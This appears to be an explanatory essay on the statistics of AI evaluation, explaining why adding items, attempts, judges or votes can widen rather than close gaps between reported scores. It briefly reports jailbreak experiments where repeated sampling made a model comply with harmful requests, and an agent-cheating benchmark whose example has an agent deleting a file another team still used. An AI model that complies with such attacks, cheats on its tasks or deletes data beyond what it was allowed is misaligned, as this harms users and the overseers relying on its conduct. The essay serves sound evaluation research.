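# When more evaluation data makes AI evaluations disagree more

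## What more evaluation data is expected to do

An AI evaluation tests how an AI system behaves. An evaluator gives the system a set of questions, tasks or prompts, grades the responses and reports a number, such as the share of mathematics problems a model solves or the share of harmful requests it agrees to help with. Companies use these numbers to compare models and to judge whether a model is safe to release. An evaluator can't test a model on every possible prompt, so every evaluation uses a sample. When a result is unreliable, the usual remedy is a larger sample.

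More evaluation data usually makes evaluations agree more. *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (2025) recomputed one language model's accuracy on random subsets of a test, starting with 10 questions and adding ten at a time up to 500. In every language, the accuracy began to steady between 250 and 500 questions. Two teams that each drew 500 questions would probably have reported similar scores, but with only 20 questions each they might well have disagreed.

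In one case, collecting more data seems to have increased disagreement between grading methods, although more data is expected to reduce it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model, and graded its answers in three ways. A keyword check passed any answer that lacked a stock refusal phrase. A classifier trained on human preferences scored answers for risk. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, followed written criteria on whether an answer refused and how specific and convincing it was. With one answer per request, all three methods gave a success rate of 0%. The paper then collected 100 answers per request, without changing the wording, and counted a request as successful if the model gave in at least once. The success rate was now 100% by the keyword check, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3, a gap of 50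 points between the highest and lowest.

The experiment was small, and the researchers did not repeat it or claim statistical significance. Their own informal reading of the answers put the rate at about 42%. But the pattern is real enough to need an explanation, and sampling noise alone is an unlikely one because it should shrink with more data.

### The square-root law

An item is one question, task, prompt or text in an evaluation, and an attempt is one sampled answer to an item. Language models usually answer with some randomness, so a model can refuse an item on one attempt and comply with the same item on the next. The multilingual test added items, while the harmful-request experiment kept its 50 items and added attempts.

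The target quantity, or estimand, is the number an evaluation is meant to estimate. Evaluators often don't state it. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US standards institute, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on all questions of that kind. Two models can differ significantly on one measure but not the other.

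An estimate can be wrong because of chance in sampling or because of systematic error. The standard error measures the effect of chance, as the typical distance between an estimate and its long-run average. Systematic error, or bias, pushes every sample in the same direction. For example, if a keyword check counts gibberish as compliance, sampling more answers will not correct the error.

For the standard error there is a simple formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen pool of similar items. If a model gets a share s of n items right, the standard error of that share is

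√(s(1 − s)/n).

At 70% accuracy on 100 items, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points. On 10,000 items it is 0.46 points. A hundredfold increase in data reduces the standard error tenfold, and halving it takes four times as many items. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors to either side, runs from about 61% to 79% on the small test and from 69.1% to 70.9% on the large one.

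The same arithmetic predicts how much two evaluators' scores should differ. If each draws a separate sample of n items from the same pool, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times the standard error of either score. That is 6.5 points at 100 items and 0.65 at 10,000, so the difference should shrink at the same rate as each score's standard error.

None of it is an argument for small tests, which are worse in nearly every respect. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, examined popular mathematics tests taken from competitions. AIME'24 has 30 problems and AMC'23 has 40, so a single question moves the score by 3.3 points on AIME'24 and 2.5 on AMC'23. One DeepSeek model's score had a standard deviation of 4.8 points over ten runs on AIME'24, and of 0.3 points over three runs on a 500-problem test.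 On AIME'24, the gains that recent papers had reported for small reasoning models fell inside the range that one unimproved model covered by luck. And here more data did what it should: averaging ten runs steadied the scores considerably. (Even that flatters the small test. Rerunning the same 30 problems cannot reveal how the score would change with 30 others.)

Small tests are still in use despite the warning. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a training method for reasoning models, still lists the thirty-question AIME as a source of illusory results. The standard way of calculating error bars also fails on very small tests, so *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it below a few hundred items. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent draws follow a bell curve.) If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula above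 gives an implausible standard error of exactly zero.

### What the law takes for granted

The square-root law is a theorem, and like any theorem it has conditions.

The target quantity must stay the same as the data grow, but in the harmful-request experiment it changed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that a model complies at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, that chance is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90, though the model is no more likely to comply on any single attempt. Each value of k therefore defines a different target. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that anyone can raise an attack's at-least-once success rate just by sampling again, and calls comparing rates from different numbers of attempts "apples-to-oranges".

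The questions have to be drawn independently and from one population. Two evaluators who sample from different pools can each converge on the right answer for their own pool and still disagree, however many questions they add. A less obvious problem is that related questions add less information than independent ones. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several of them together. Miller found a standard error on DROP of 0.44 with the ordinary formula and 1.34 after allowing for this grouping, so the test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many unrelated questions.

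The scores also need a finite variance, which means extreme values must be rare enough that the average squared distance from the mean is finite. Right-or-wrong scores always meet this condition because they can only be 0 or 1. Quantities with no upper limit, such as the money an AI agent loses in a simulated market, may have infinite variance.

Lastly, the result has to be an average. Suppose a researcher feeds ten sentences to a language model and records how strongly one neuron, a single unit in the network, responds to each:

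2, 3, 1, 4, 2, 3, 9, 2, 1, 3

The average is 3 and the maximum is 9. The argmax is the item that produced the maximum, here the seventh sentence. The tail is the extreme part of the distribution, where rare and very large values lie, and the 9 is the only one of these ten numbers that comes from it.

If an eleventh sentence is added with a response of 9.1, the average moves from 3 to about 3.6, and a few hundred ordinary sentences would bring it back down. The maximum rises by only 0.1. But the argmax changes from the seventh sentence to the eleventh, which may be about something else, so a researcher who had described the neuron by its top sentence must now describe it again. More sentences will make the average more stable, but they can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged. How far the maximum rises depends on the tail of the distribution, the part about which a sample holds the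 least information.

### Five meanings of "more data"

Evaluators say "more data" of at least five different things, and the square-root law covers only one of them without further conditions.

That one is more items: new questions from the same pool, one graded answer each, averaged.

The effect of more attempts per item depends on how the evaluator scores them. Averaging them reduces the random variation in the model's answers but, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, not the variation from which questions the test contains. If the evaluator instead counts an item as solved, or a safeguard as broken, when any attempt succeeds, the score rises with more attempts. Citing the February 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported that one kind of attack on the model, operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, succeeded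 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) advises evaluators to take only as many attempts per prompt as their claims require and to use the rest of their budget for more prompts. It adds that n attempts cannot resolve a success probability below 1/n.

More votes means more opinions on the same answers, from people or from AI models that act as judges. Votes help to the extent that voters err independently, and AI judges do not. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences, with 100 human annotations per pair supplying the reference answer. The models shared so many mistakes that together they provided about as much information as two independent voters. By Kohli's formula, a panel of such judges could never provide more than about 2.6 independent voters'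 worth of information, however many judges joined. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) calculated that a different panel of ten judges was equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that treating the ten as independent understates the variance of their average vote by a factor of 2.85.

Even a very large number of votes can leave the top place unsettled. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, found that removing 0.003% of the site's votes could change which model ranked first. This shows that the leader's margin was thin, but it is a worst case and not a forecast of what random variation would do, because they searched for the most damaging votes to remove.

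In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, more data tends to mean running more text or images through the model while researchers observe its parts. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) increased the number of images from 100 to 50,000 and got more accurate descriptions of what individual neurons respond to, with most of its measures converging at the usual square-root rate. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found that neurons in the language model BERT seemed to encode a single simple concept on one dataset but no longer fitted that description on another. The results may differ because more data from the same collection makes a description more accurate, while data from a new collection can lead to a different description.

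Finally, more evaluation data can mean comparing more candidates. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated a developer who privately tests several variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and publishes only the best scorer. In a family of models with an average score of 1200, testing 20 variants raised the top score by about 50 points compared with no private testing. Some of that gain comes from picking a variant that scored well by luck, and testing more variants would increase this effect.

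### Four ways a disagreement can behave

When two evaluators disagree and keep collecting data, several things can happen to the gap between them. These outcomes look alike in a summary but have different causes.

With more evaluation data, the disagreement between two evaluations can grow, meaning that their reported numbers move further apart. The gap between the keyword check and the Qwen3 grader grew from 0 to 50 points. Shrinking error bars can't explain this increase, because the gap is measured in percentage points.

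More data can shrink the error bars on two evaluations without shrinking the gap between them. Two evaluators might test the same model, at about 70% accuracy, on separate samples, with one giving credit for half-finished answers, which adds 2 points to the score. With 100 items each, the standard error of the difference is 6.5 points, so the gap is easily missed. With 10,000 items each, the standard error is 0.65 points, the gap is about three standard errors wide, and each evaluator has good statistical grounds for thinking the other wrong. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey on the 2024 US presidential election. The errors for Donald Trump were within the normal range in small states such as Vermont and Wyoming but exceeded ten standard errors in states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas.

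More data may never reduce disagreement over a choice, such as which of two models is better. If the models are exactly equally good and two evaluators each draw their own items and name the better model, the evaluators will contradict each other about half the time, whether they use 1,000 items or a million. This happens even though their score estimates converge, because there is no correct verdict to converge on. If one model is truly a point better, the contradictions do disappear, but slowly. At around 70% accuracy, the two evaluators would still disagree 49% of the time with 100 items each and 12% of the time with 10,000.

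The gap between two graders can also grow and then shrink as the number of attempts increases. Suppose a lenient grader counts 3% of a model's answers to each harmful request as successes, a strict grader counts 1%, and attempts are independent. On single attempts, the graders differ by 2 points. If they instead count the requests that succeed at least once in 50 attempts, the lenient grader's rate is 78% and the strict grader's is 40%. At 500 attempts, both rates exceed 99%. Whether an evaluator sees divergence or agreement therefore depends on the number of attempts. Grading mistakes can similarly make different models' scores converge after many attempts. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) notes this effect for image generators, where false passes accumulate for every model and shrink the differences between them.

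It is hard to tell which of these Nguyen and colleagues observed. The gap between their graders was larger at 100 answers per request than at one, but those two points don't show what would happen with more answers. If every request has some small chance of drawing an answer that satisfies the Qwen3 grader, that grader's 50% will keep rising toward the keyword check's 100% as more answers are sampled, and the gap will close. If half the requests have no such chance, the gap will stay at 50 points.

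## The view that disagreement is noise and more data removes it

The simplest explanation for two conflicting AI evaluations is that both were too small. One evaluator happened to draw easier questions, or the model happened to answer them well, and the scores differ by about as much as chance would produce. On this view, the evaluators can resolve the conflict with more data, or a better analysis of the data they have, without looking for a flaw in either evaluation.

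The case for this view is strong, because noise in AI evaluations is large and fairly predictable. HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 problems. Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% on it must differ by about 11 points for the ordinary comparison to be statistically significant. Many of the differences in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models are not significant by this method. Anyone who proposes a deeper cause for a disagreement first has to show that the gap is larger than chance would produce.

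### Data noise and prediction noise

Wang divides the total noise in a score into two parts. Data noise comes from which questions the test happens to contain, and prediction noise comes from which answers the model happens to give. Their variances add up:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of all questions and a 50% chance on the other half, so its true accuracy is 70%. The success rates lie 0.2 above and below the average, so the data variance is 0.2², or 0.04. The prediction variance is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.17. The two variances add up to 0.21, which equals the 0.7 × 0.3 in the ordinary standard error formula.

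With 100 questions and one answer to each, the standard error is 4.6 points. Ten answers per question reduce the prediction variance to 0.017 and the standard error to 2.4 points. More answers per question can't bring the standard error below 2 points, because the data noise remains.

Averaging reduces prediction noise without changing the quantity being measured. Other methods, such as making the model's answers less random or taking a majority vote among several answers, can also change the model's average score, so the evaluator ends up measuring something slightly different.

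Data noise matters only to an evaluator who wants what NIST calls generalized accuracy. Wang's example of a case where it doesn't matter is a driving theory test with a published list of questions, because a learner only has to know the list.

### Comparing models on the same questions

If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, the second student may simply have had an easier exam. The same 10-point gap means more if both sat the same exam. Statisticians call this a paired comparison. For two models A and B, the variance of the difference on a question is

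Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how far the two models succeed and fail on the same questions. Language models tend to find the same questions hard, so the covariance is often large and the difference between two models is less noisy than their separate scores would suggest.

Pairing works best together with averaging. Pairing removes much of the data noise, because a hard question lowers both scores, but it leaves the luck in each model's own answers, which averaging reduces. Wang gives these approximate figures for HumanEval:

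| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Separate comparison | 6 points | 12 points |
| Separate, with averaging | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, with averaging | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

How much averaging helps depends on which kind of noise is left after pairing. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang used 1,000 answers per question and found that the standard error from prediction noise was about twice that from data noise for typical pairs of models, so its variance was about four times as large. If the data noise is 1 unit, the total standard error with one answer per question is √(1 + 4), or 2.2 units. Averaging four answers per question reduces it to 1.4 units, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 1.1. Nearly all the benefit comes from the first dozen or so answers.

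Whether two evaluators disagree can depend on how they analyze the data. Wang's paper compares two training runs that began from the same model, using SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks. Analyzing the two runs separately showed no meaningful difference. A paired comparison put the gap at 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Averaging the results of five successive versions from each run raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors. Two evaluators could have reached opposite conclusions from this experiment, and a better analysis and a few more answers per task would have resolved the disagreement.

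How much noise matters also depends on the size of the differences a test is meant to detect. A standard error of 3 points hardly matters if good and bad models score 40 points apart, but it is a serious problem if they score 2 points apart. Developers who use small training experiments to plan larger ones therefore look at a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is how well the benchmark separates better models from worse ones, and the noise is how much a model's score varies between training steps. Dropping a noisy group of questions can improve the ratio, so a smaller test is sometimes more reliable. However, this measure of noise doesn't include data noise, because the model answers the same questions at every training step.

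### Adding questions and raters

The spread of scores does shrink as a test gets larger. Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation*, tested two language models in 16 African languages on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They scored the models on repeated random samples of 50 to 500 examples and measured how much accuracy varied between samples. The spread was greatest at 50 to 100 examples, fell steeply and levelled off at around 300.

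The square-root law predicts a curve of roughly this shape, so the levelling-off is not in itself evidence of a limit on what more data can do. For a model with 50% accuracy, the standard error is 7.1 points at 50 examples, 2.9 at 300 and 2.2 at 500. The first 250 extra examples reduce it by 4.2 points, and the next 200 by only 0.7. Tiwari and colleagues recommend at least 300 examples, which is a sensible minimum, but at 70% accuracy the 95% interval would still extend about 5 points either way.

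One of their findings does not fit. In Yoruba, average accuracy fell steadily as the samples grew, and the researchers concluded that small samples contain too few hard examples and so overstate the models' accuracy. Random sampling should not have this effect, because a random sample of 50 contains, on average, the same share of hard examples as a random sample of 500. More likely, they repeated the draws too few times or the draws were not fully random. Both models showed the decline, but that is weak confirmation if both were scored on the same samples.

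Human judgment is another source of noise. To test whether a model can recognize toxic comments, for example, researchers compare its answers with labels from people, who often disagree. With a fixed budget, having more people label each comment means labeling fewer comments.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *Forest vs Tree*, using five sets of real ratings on subjects such as toxicity and chatbot safety. They simulated one model that answered as the human raters did and another that was somewhat worse, then checked how many ratings a statistical test needed to tell them apart. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one performance measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of the work for Google Research, Korn and Welty (2026) write that the usual one to five raters per item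 are often too few.

How best to split the budget between items and raters depends on what the evaluator measures. More items generally help more than extra raters if a model only has to match the majority opinion, but the evaluator needs more raters per item if the model has to reproduce the range of opinion. Suppose 60% of people would call one comment toxic and 90% would call another toxic. Three raters will all call the first toxic 22% of the time and the second 73% of the time, so three ratings are often too few to distinguish a divisive comment from a clear case. Adding thousands of other comments won't show how opinion divides on these two.

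These calculations treated every rating as independent. In practice, one person rates many items, and a strict rater is strict about all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn et al., 2026) accounted for this with a toxicity dataset in which the same raters had labelled comments in batches of 20. Detecting a difference in accuracy between two models took 500 ratings when the simulation ignored the batches, and 2,500 when it kept each batch of comments and raters together. This was an easy case, because the researchers had randomly altered 30% of the worse model's responses. Models closer in quality would need more ratings.

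### Why more runs cannot replace more scenarios

The same problem arises when an evaluator repeats a few tasks many times. Tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, often work this way because each task takes a lot of effort to build. Suppose an evaluator writes m scenarios, runs an agent r times in each and reports the average rate of some behavior, such as cheating. Each scenario has its own true rate. Let B be the variance of those rates between scenarios, and W the average variance between runs within a scenario. If the scenarios are independent draws from a larger pool, and the runs within each are independent too, the variance of the reported average is

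B/m + W/(mr).

Increasing r shrinks only the second term, because the first does not depend on r. More runs give a more precise estimate of the rate for each scenario in the test, but no information about scenarios the evaluator did not write.

For a worked example, suppose an agent cheats in 20% of runs in one-fifth of all possible scenarios, and never in the rest. Its overall cheating rate is 4%. The variance between scenarios, B, is 0.2 × 0.2² − 0.04², or 0.0064. The variance within them, W, is 0.2 × (0.2 × 0.8), or 0.032. The formula then gives these standard errors:

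| Scenarios | Runs per scenario | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 3.9 points |
| 25 | 5 | 125 | 2.3 points |
| 25 | 20 | 500 | 1.8 points |
| 25 | 100 | 2,500 | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.9 points |

With 25 scenarios, the standard error never falls below 1.6 points, no matter how many runs the evaluator adds. Five hundred runs spread over 100 scenarios give a better estimate than 2,500 runs of the same 25 scenarios.

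The benefit of extra runs depends on how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. If the agent cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario, B would be zero and extra runs would help as much as extra scenarios. If it always cheated in 4% of scenarios and never in the others, W would be zero and extra runs would leave the standard error at 3.9 points.

A real test of this size appeared in December 2026 in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. The test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large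 file that another team was still using.

The tracker's home page does not give the number of runs. Faisal, writing for the technology news site Paktechstan, reports that the 25 scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated "each variant" five times. Some scenarios probably have several variants. With one variant per scenario, each model would have 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8 points, but GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% and Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% are not.

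For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, without a confidence level. More runs might narrow it, but only so far, because the test has just 25 scenarios. Scenarios within one environment may also resemble each other, which could limit the narrowing further. If they are very similar, the test has closer to 11 independent units than 25.

None of this casts doubt on the largest differences in the ranking. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, and the standard error of that figure would be about 10 points even in the worst case, where all the variance is between scenarios. The order of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon is less certain. Both models were tested on the same scenarios, so a paired comparison would be more informative than their separate intervals.

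People who regard disagreement as noise can accept all of this, since the formula comes from their own theory. It explains how a disagreement can persist even with much more data. Suppose two evaluators each write their own 25 scenarios for the agent in the worked example. As they add runs, the typical gap between their results settles at about 2.3 points (√2 × 1.6). If they calculate error bars from the runs alone, the standard error of the difference is only 0.5 points after 100 runs per scenario, so a gap of 2.3 points looks decisive. They have mistakenly counted runs as if they were scenarios. If they had shared one set of 25 scenarios, more runs would have brought their results closer together, but both would have approached the same slightly wrong answer.

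### Which disagreements noise explains

Noise fully explains a disagreement when two evaluators sample from the same pool, grade and average the results in the same way, and get scores whose difference is consistent with their standard errors. If noise is the cause, the typical gap between scores should be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent units, which may be questions, scenarios, environments or raters, depending on the evaluation.

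That is a prediction about the average over many pairs of evaluators, and a single pair may not follow it. If two evaluators are estimating the same number and both double their data, the gap between their estimates will widen about 35% of the time by chance, assuming their errors follow a bell curve. With ten times the data, the gap will end up wider than it began about 19% of the time, and with a hundred times the data, about 6%. A single report of two evaluations whose results moved further apart as data was added is therefore weak evidence of a cause other than chance, unless the new gap is also large relative to its standard error.

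The 50-point gap that Nguyen and colleagues found between their graders is too large to be sampling noise. Its standard error is about 7 points if the 50 requests are independent, so another 50 requests might have produced a gap of 40 or 60 points, but almost certainly not zero. Both graders scored the same answers, so the gap also can't be due to one of them getting a more favorable set.

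## The view that large samples make systematic error look certain

If two evaluators make different systematic errors, their scores settle on different numbers as they collect more data, and each evaluator becomes more certain of its own result.

Suppose the true value is θ, one evaluator's scores average θ + b₁, and the other's average θ + b₂. With enough data, the gap between them settles at b₁ − b₂, which does not depend on the sample size n. The standard error of the gap is s/√n, where s reflects how much individual results vary. The size of the gap in standard errors is therefore

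(b₁ − b₂)√n / s.

Four times as much data doubles this ratio, and a hundred times as much multiplies it by ten.

### One judge, two systems

*Comparison requires valid measurement* has an example in which the mistakes are hard to notice. Two AI systems, A and B, each give in to exactly half of all attacks. One AI judge grades the answers of both and is right 80% of the time on each. On System A, it recognizes 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes. On System B, those figures are 90% and 30%. If α is the true attack success rate, the rate an evaluator should expect to measure is

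(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)).

That gives 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 for System A and 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 for System B. System B looks 14 points less safe, although the two are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both.

| Attacks on each system | Expected false difference | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
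| 100 | 14 points | 7.0 points | 2 |
| 1,000 | 14 points | 2.2 points | 6 |
| 10,000 | 14 points | 0.7 points | 20 |

About half of such comparisons would find a statistically significant difference with 100 attacks on each system, and about 98% would with 400, so a larger test is more likely to lead to the false conclusion.

The same arithmetic applies if two evaluators test one system on separate samples, using judges with these two sets of error rates. Their results move slightly closer together as the samples grow. With 10 attacks each, luck and bias together put their scores about 21 points apart on average, and with large samples the difference falls to 14. The disagreement persists and becomes visible with more data, but it doesn't grow. A fixed grading error therefore cannot by itself explain the growing gap that Nguyen and colleagues found when they added attempts.

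Judges make different mistakes on different systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites an earlier study of jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to answer harmful requests, in which two judges ranked the same pair of models in opposite orders. A rule-based judge put the attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT put it at 64% and 36%. The earlier study also found that both kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of responding safely for harm, which rarely happened with other models. Some attacks can cause the same problem by adding strings of nonsense to a request, which may lead the model to produce a confused answer that a judge counts as a success.

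### When two attack success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* sets out two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison meaningful.

One condition is conceptual coherence, which means that the target quantities are worth comparing. No one would judge a new medical treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate, however many patients took part. Attack success rates fail this condition if, for example, they come from different numbers of attempts.

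The other is measurement validity, which means that the measured rates reflect the target quantities. The example of Systems A and B is coherent but not valid, because the judge's errors differ between the systems. Badly chosen prompts can also make a measurement invalid. One widely used set of 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. The paper found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten prompts on political activities, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence about safety, and collecting more answers to them would not fix this.

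The paper recommends that evaluators report a judge's error rates, not just its overall accuracy, separately for each system and each type of attack.

### Samples that are not random

Even with a perfect grader, an estimate can be wrong if some cases are more likely than others to enter the sample. An evaluation built from conversations that users chose to report has this problem, as do opt-in surveys. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error:

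sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, or n/N for a sample of n from a population of N. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much the quantity of interest varies across the population. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between a member's value and whether that member is in the sample. If people with high values are more likely to take part, ρ is positive and the sample average is too high. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, typically around 1/√N. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any sample as long as the recorded values are true.

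A very small ρ can cause a large error. From a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump. Suppose that half of all voters support a candidate and 1% of the electorate, about 2.3 million people, answers a survey. A ρ of −0.005 then means that 0.95% of the candidate's supporters respond, compared with 1.05% of other voters. Few pollsters would notice this difference, but it lowers the survey's estimate of the candidate's support to 47.5%, an error of 2.5 points. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.03 points, so the estimate is about 76 standard errors from the true value.

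Meng also calculated an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate. It is approximately

f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ².

For the survey of 2.3 million people, that comes to (0.01/0.99)/0.005², or about 400. Meng wrote that "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." If the pollster sent ten times as many invitations and people's response habits stayed the same, the candidate would still get 47.5%, but the error bars would be about a third as wide.

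The formula can't correct a survey without outside information. Everyone in the sample responded, so the sample alone contains no direct evidence of how responding relates to opinion. Meng could calculate ρ for the 2016 survey only because the election had since revealed the true result.

### The test on vaccination surveys

Researchers could also compare large surveys with a known answer for COVID-19 vaccination, because US health authorities counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, Nature, 2021) checked three surveys against the official count of adults who had received a first dose.

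| Survey | Typical size | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |

The official count was imperfect too. If it was off by up to 5%, the Delphi–Facebook overestimate could have been anywhere from 14 to 20 points, still far outside the survey's tiny margin of error. In April 2021, the survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. The much wider Axios–Ipsos intervals included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

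Part of the reason was that Delphi–Facebook underrepresented people without a four-year college degree by nearly 20 points and didn't adjust for education. These people were less likely to be vaccinated. But the Census survey did adjust for education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. The two surveys also asked almost identical questions about willingness to get a vaccine, yet in late March Delphi–Facebook's state estimates of the share willing were 8.5 points lower on average than the Census survey's.

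The errors grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, but sample size was not the cause, because the size of each wave stayed roughly constant. Bradley and colleagues suggest that people's response habits may not have changed either. Early in 2021, vaccination depended mostly on eligibility. Later it depended more on personal choice, which may be more closely related to whether someone answers surveys.

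*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the study, objected that Meng's framework leaves out survey errors other than sampling bias and doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. The first objection is a fair point about how to interpret ρ, because Bradley and colleagues calculated it from each survey's total error, which includes errors from sources such as question wording. Their study did offer some evidence on trends, finding that both big surveys overestimated how fast vaccination was rising.

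Surveys in other countries had similar problems. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found an average error of 37% in a survey with a median of 25,000 responses and 14% in one with 2,700. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates and found that 29 differed significantly, with a median error of 9.8 points. Small surveys can be wrong too. Of three further small and medium-sized US surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined, two missed the official figure. A small survey's main advantage is that its wide error bars make it less misleading when it is wrong.

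### AI judges and crowdsourced votes

An evaluator who uses an AI judge must choose a model and write its instructions. Another evaluator might reasonably choose differently, and adding test items does not reduce the effect of that choice. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary 95% confidence intervals on Chatbot Arena data became less reliable as the number of items grew. Intervals that accounted for the choice of judge and prompt kept their 95% coverage.

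Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70%, and switching judges typically moves its score by 2 points in either direction. An evaluator picks one judge and calculates error bars from the number of items alone. The supposed 95% interval then contains the true accuracy about 93% of the time with 100 items, 75% with 1,000, and 34% with 10,000.

The choice of judge can be one of the largest sources of uncertainty in an evaluation. Messing broke down the uncertainty in a safety benchmark, using 141 answers from four models. Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and judges' disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but cost nine times as much.

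Kohli found that judges share mistakes, which makes averaging over them less helpful. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used answers from hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions and found that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes. A panel of strong judges may therefore agree closely and still be wrong. Messing's method can't detect this, because it measures how much judges differ, not whether they are right.

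Visitors to Chatbot Arena choose whether to vote, so Meng's formula applies to these crowdsourced votes as it does to an opt-in survey. But no one can calculate ρ for them, because there is no official count of what all chatbot users prefer. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) analyzed passively collected data from complex social systems and reached a conclusion similar to Meng's, that adding data is a very inefficient remedy for poor sampling.

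### Evaluators who interpret the same evidence differently

In the cases so far, the evaluators disagreed because their measurements differed. They can also disagree about what the same results mean, and then more data can increase their disagreement.

Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, watch the same series of safety tests on a model. Ana expects a safe model to pass 80% of the tests and an unsafe one to pass 20%. Ben expects 84% and 16%. Each of them also allows a 1% chance that the tests have nothing to do with safety, in which case any pass rate is equally likely. At the start, Ana thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the model is safe, and Ben thinks there is a one-third chance. The model then passes exactly 80% of the tests. If both update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, this is what happens:

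| Tests | Ana's probability that the model is safe | Ben's probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% | 33 points |
| 50 | over 99% | over 99% | under 1 point |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 86% | 14 points |
| 2,000 | over 99% | 35% | 65 points |
| Unlimited | 100% | 33% | 67 points |

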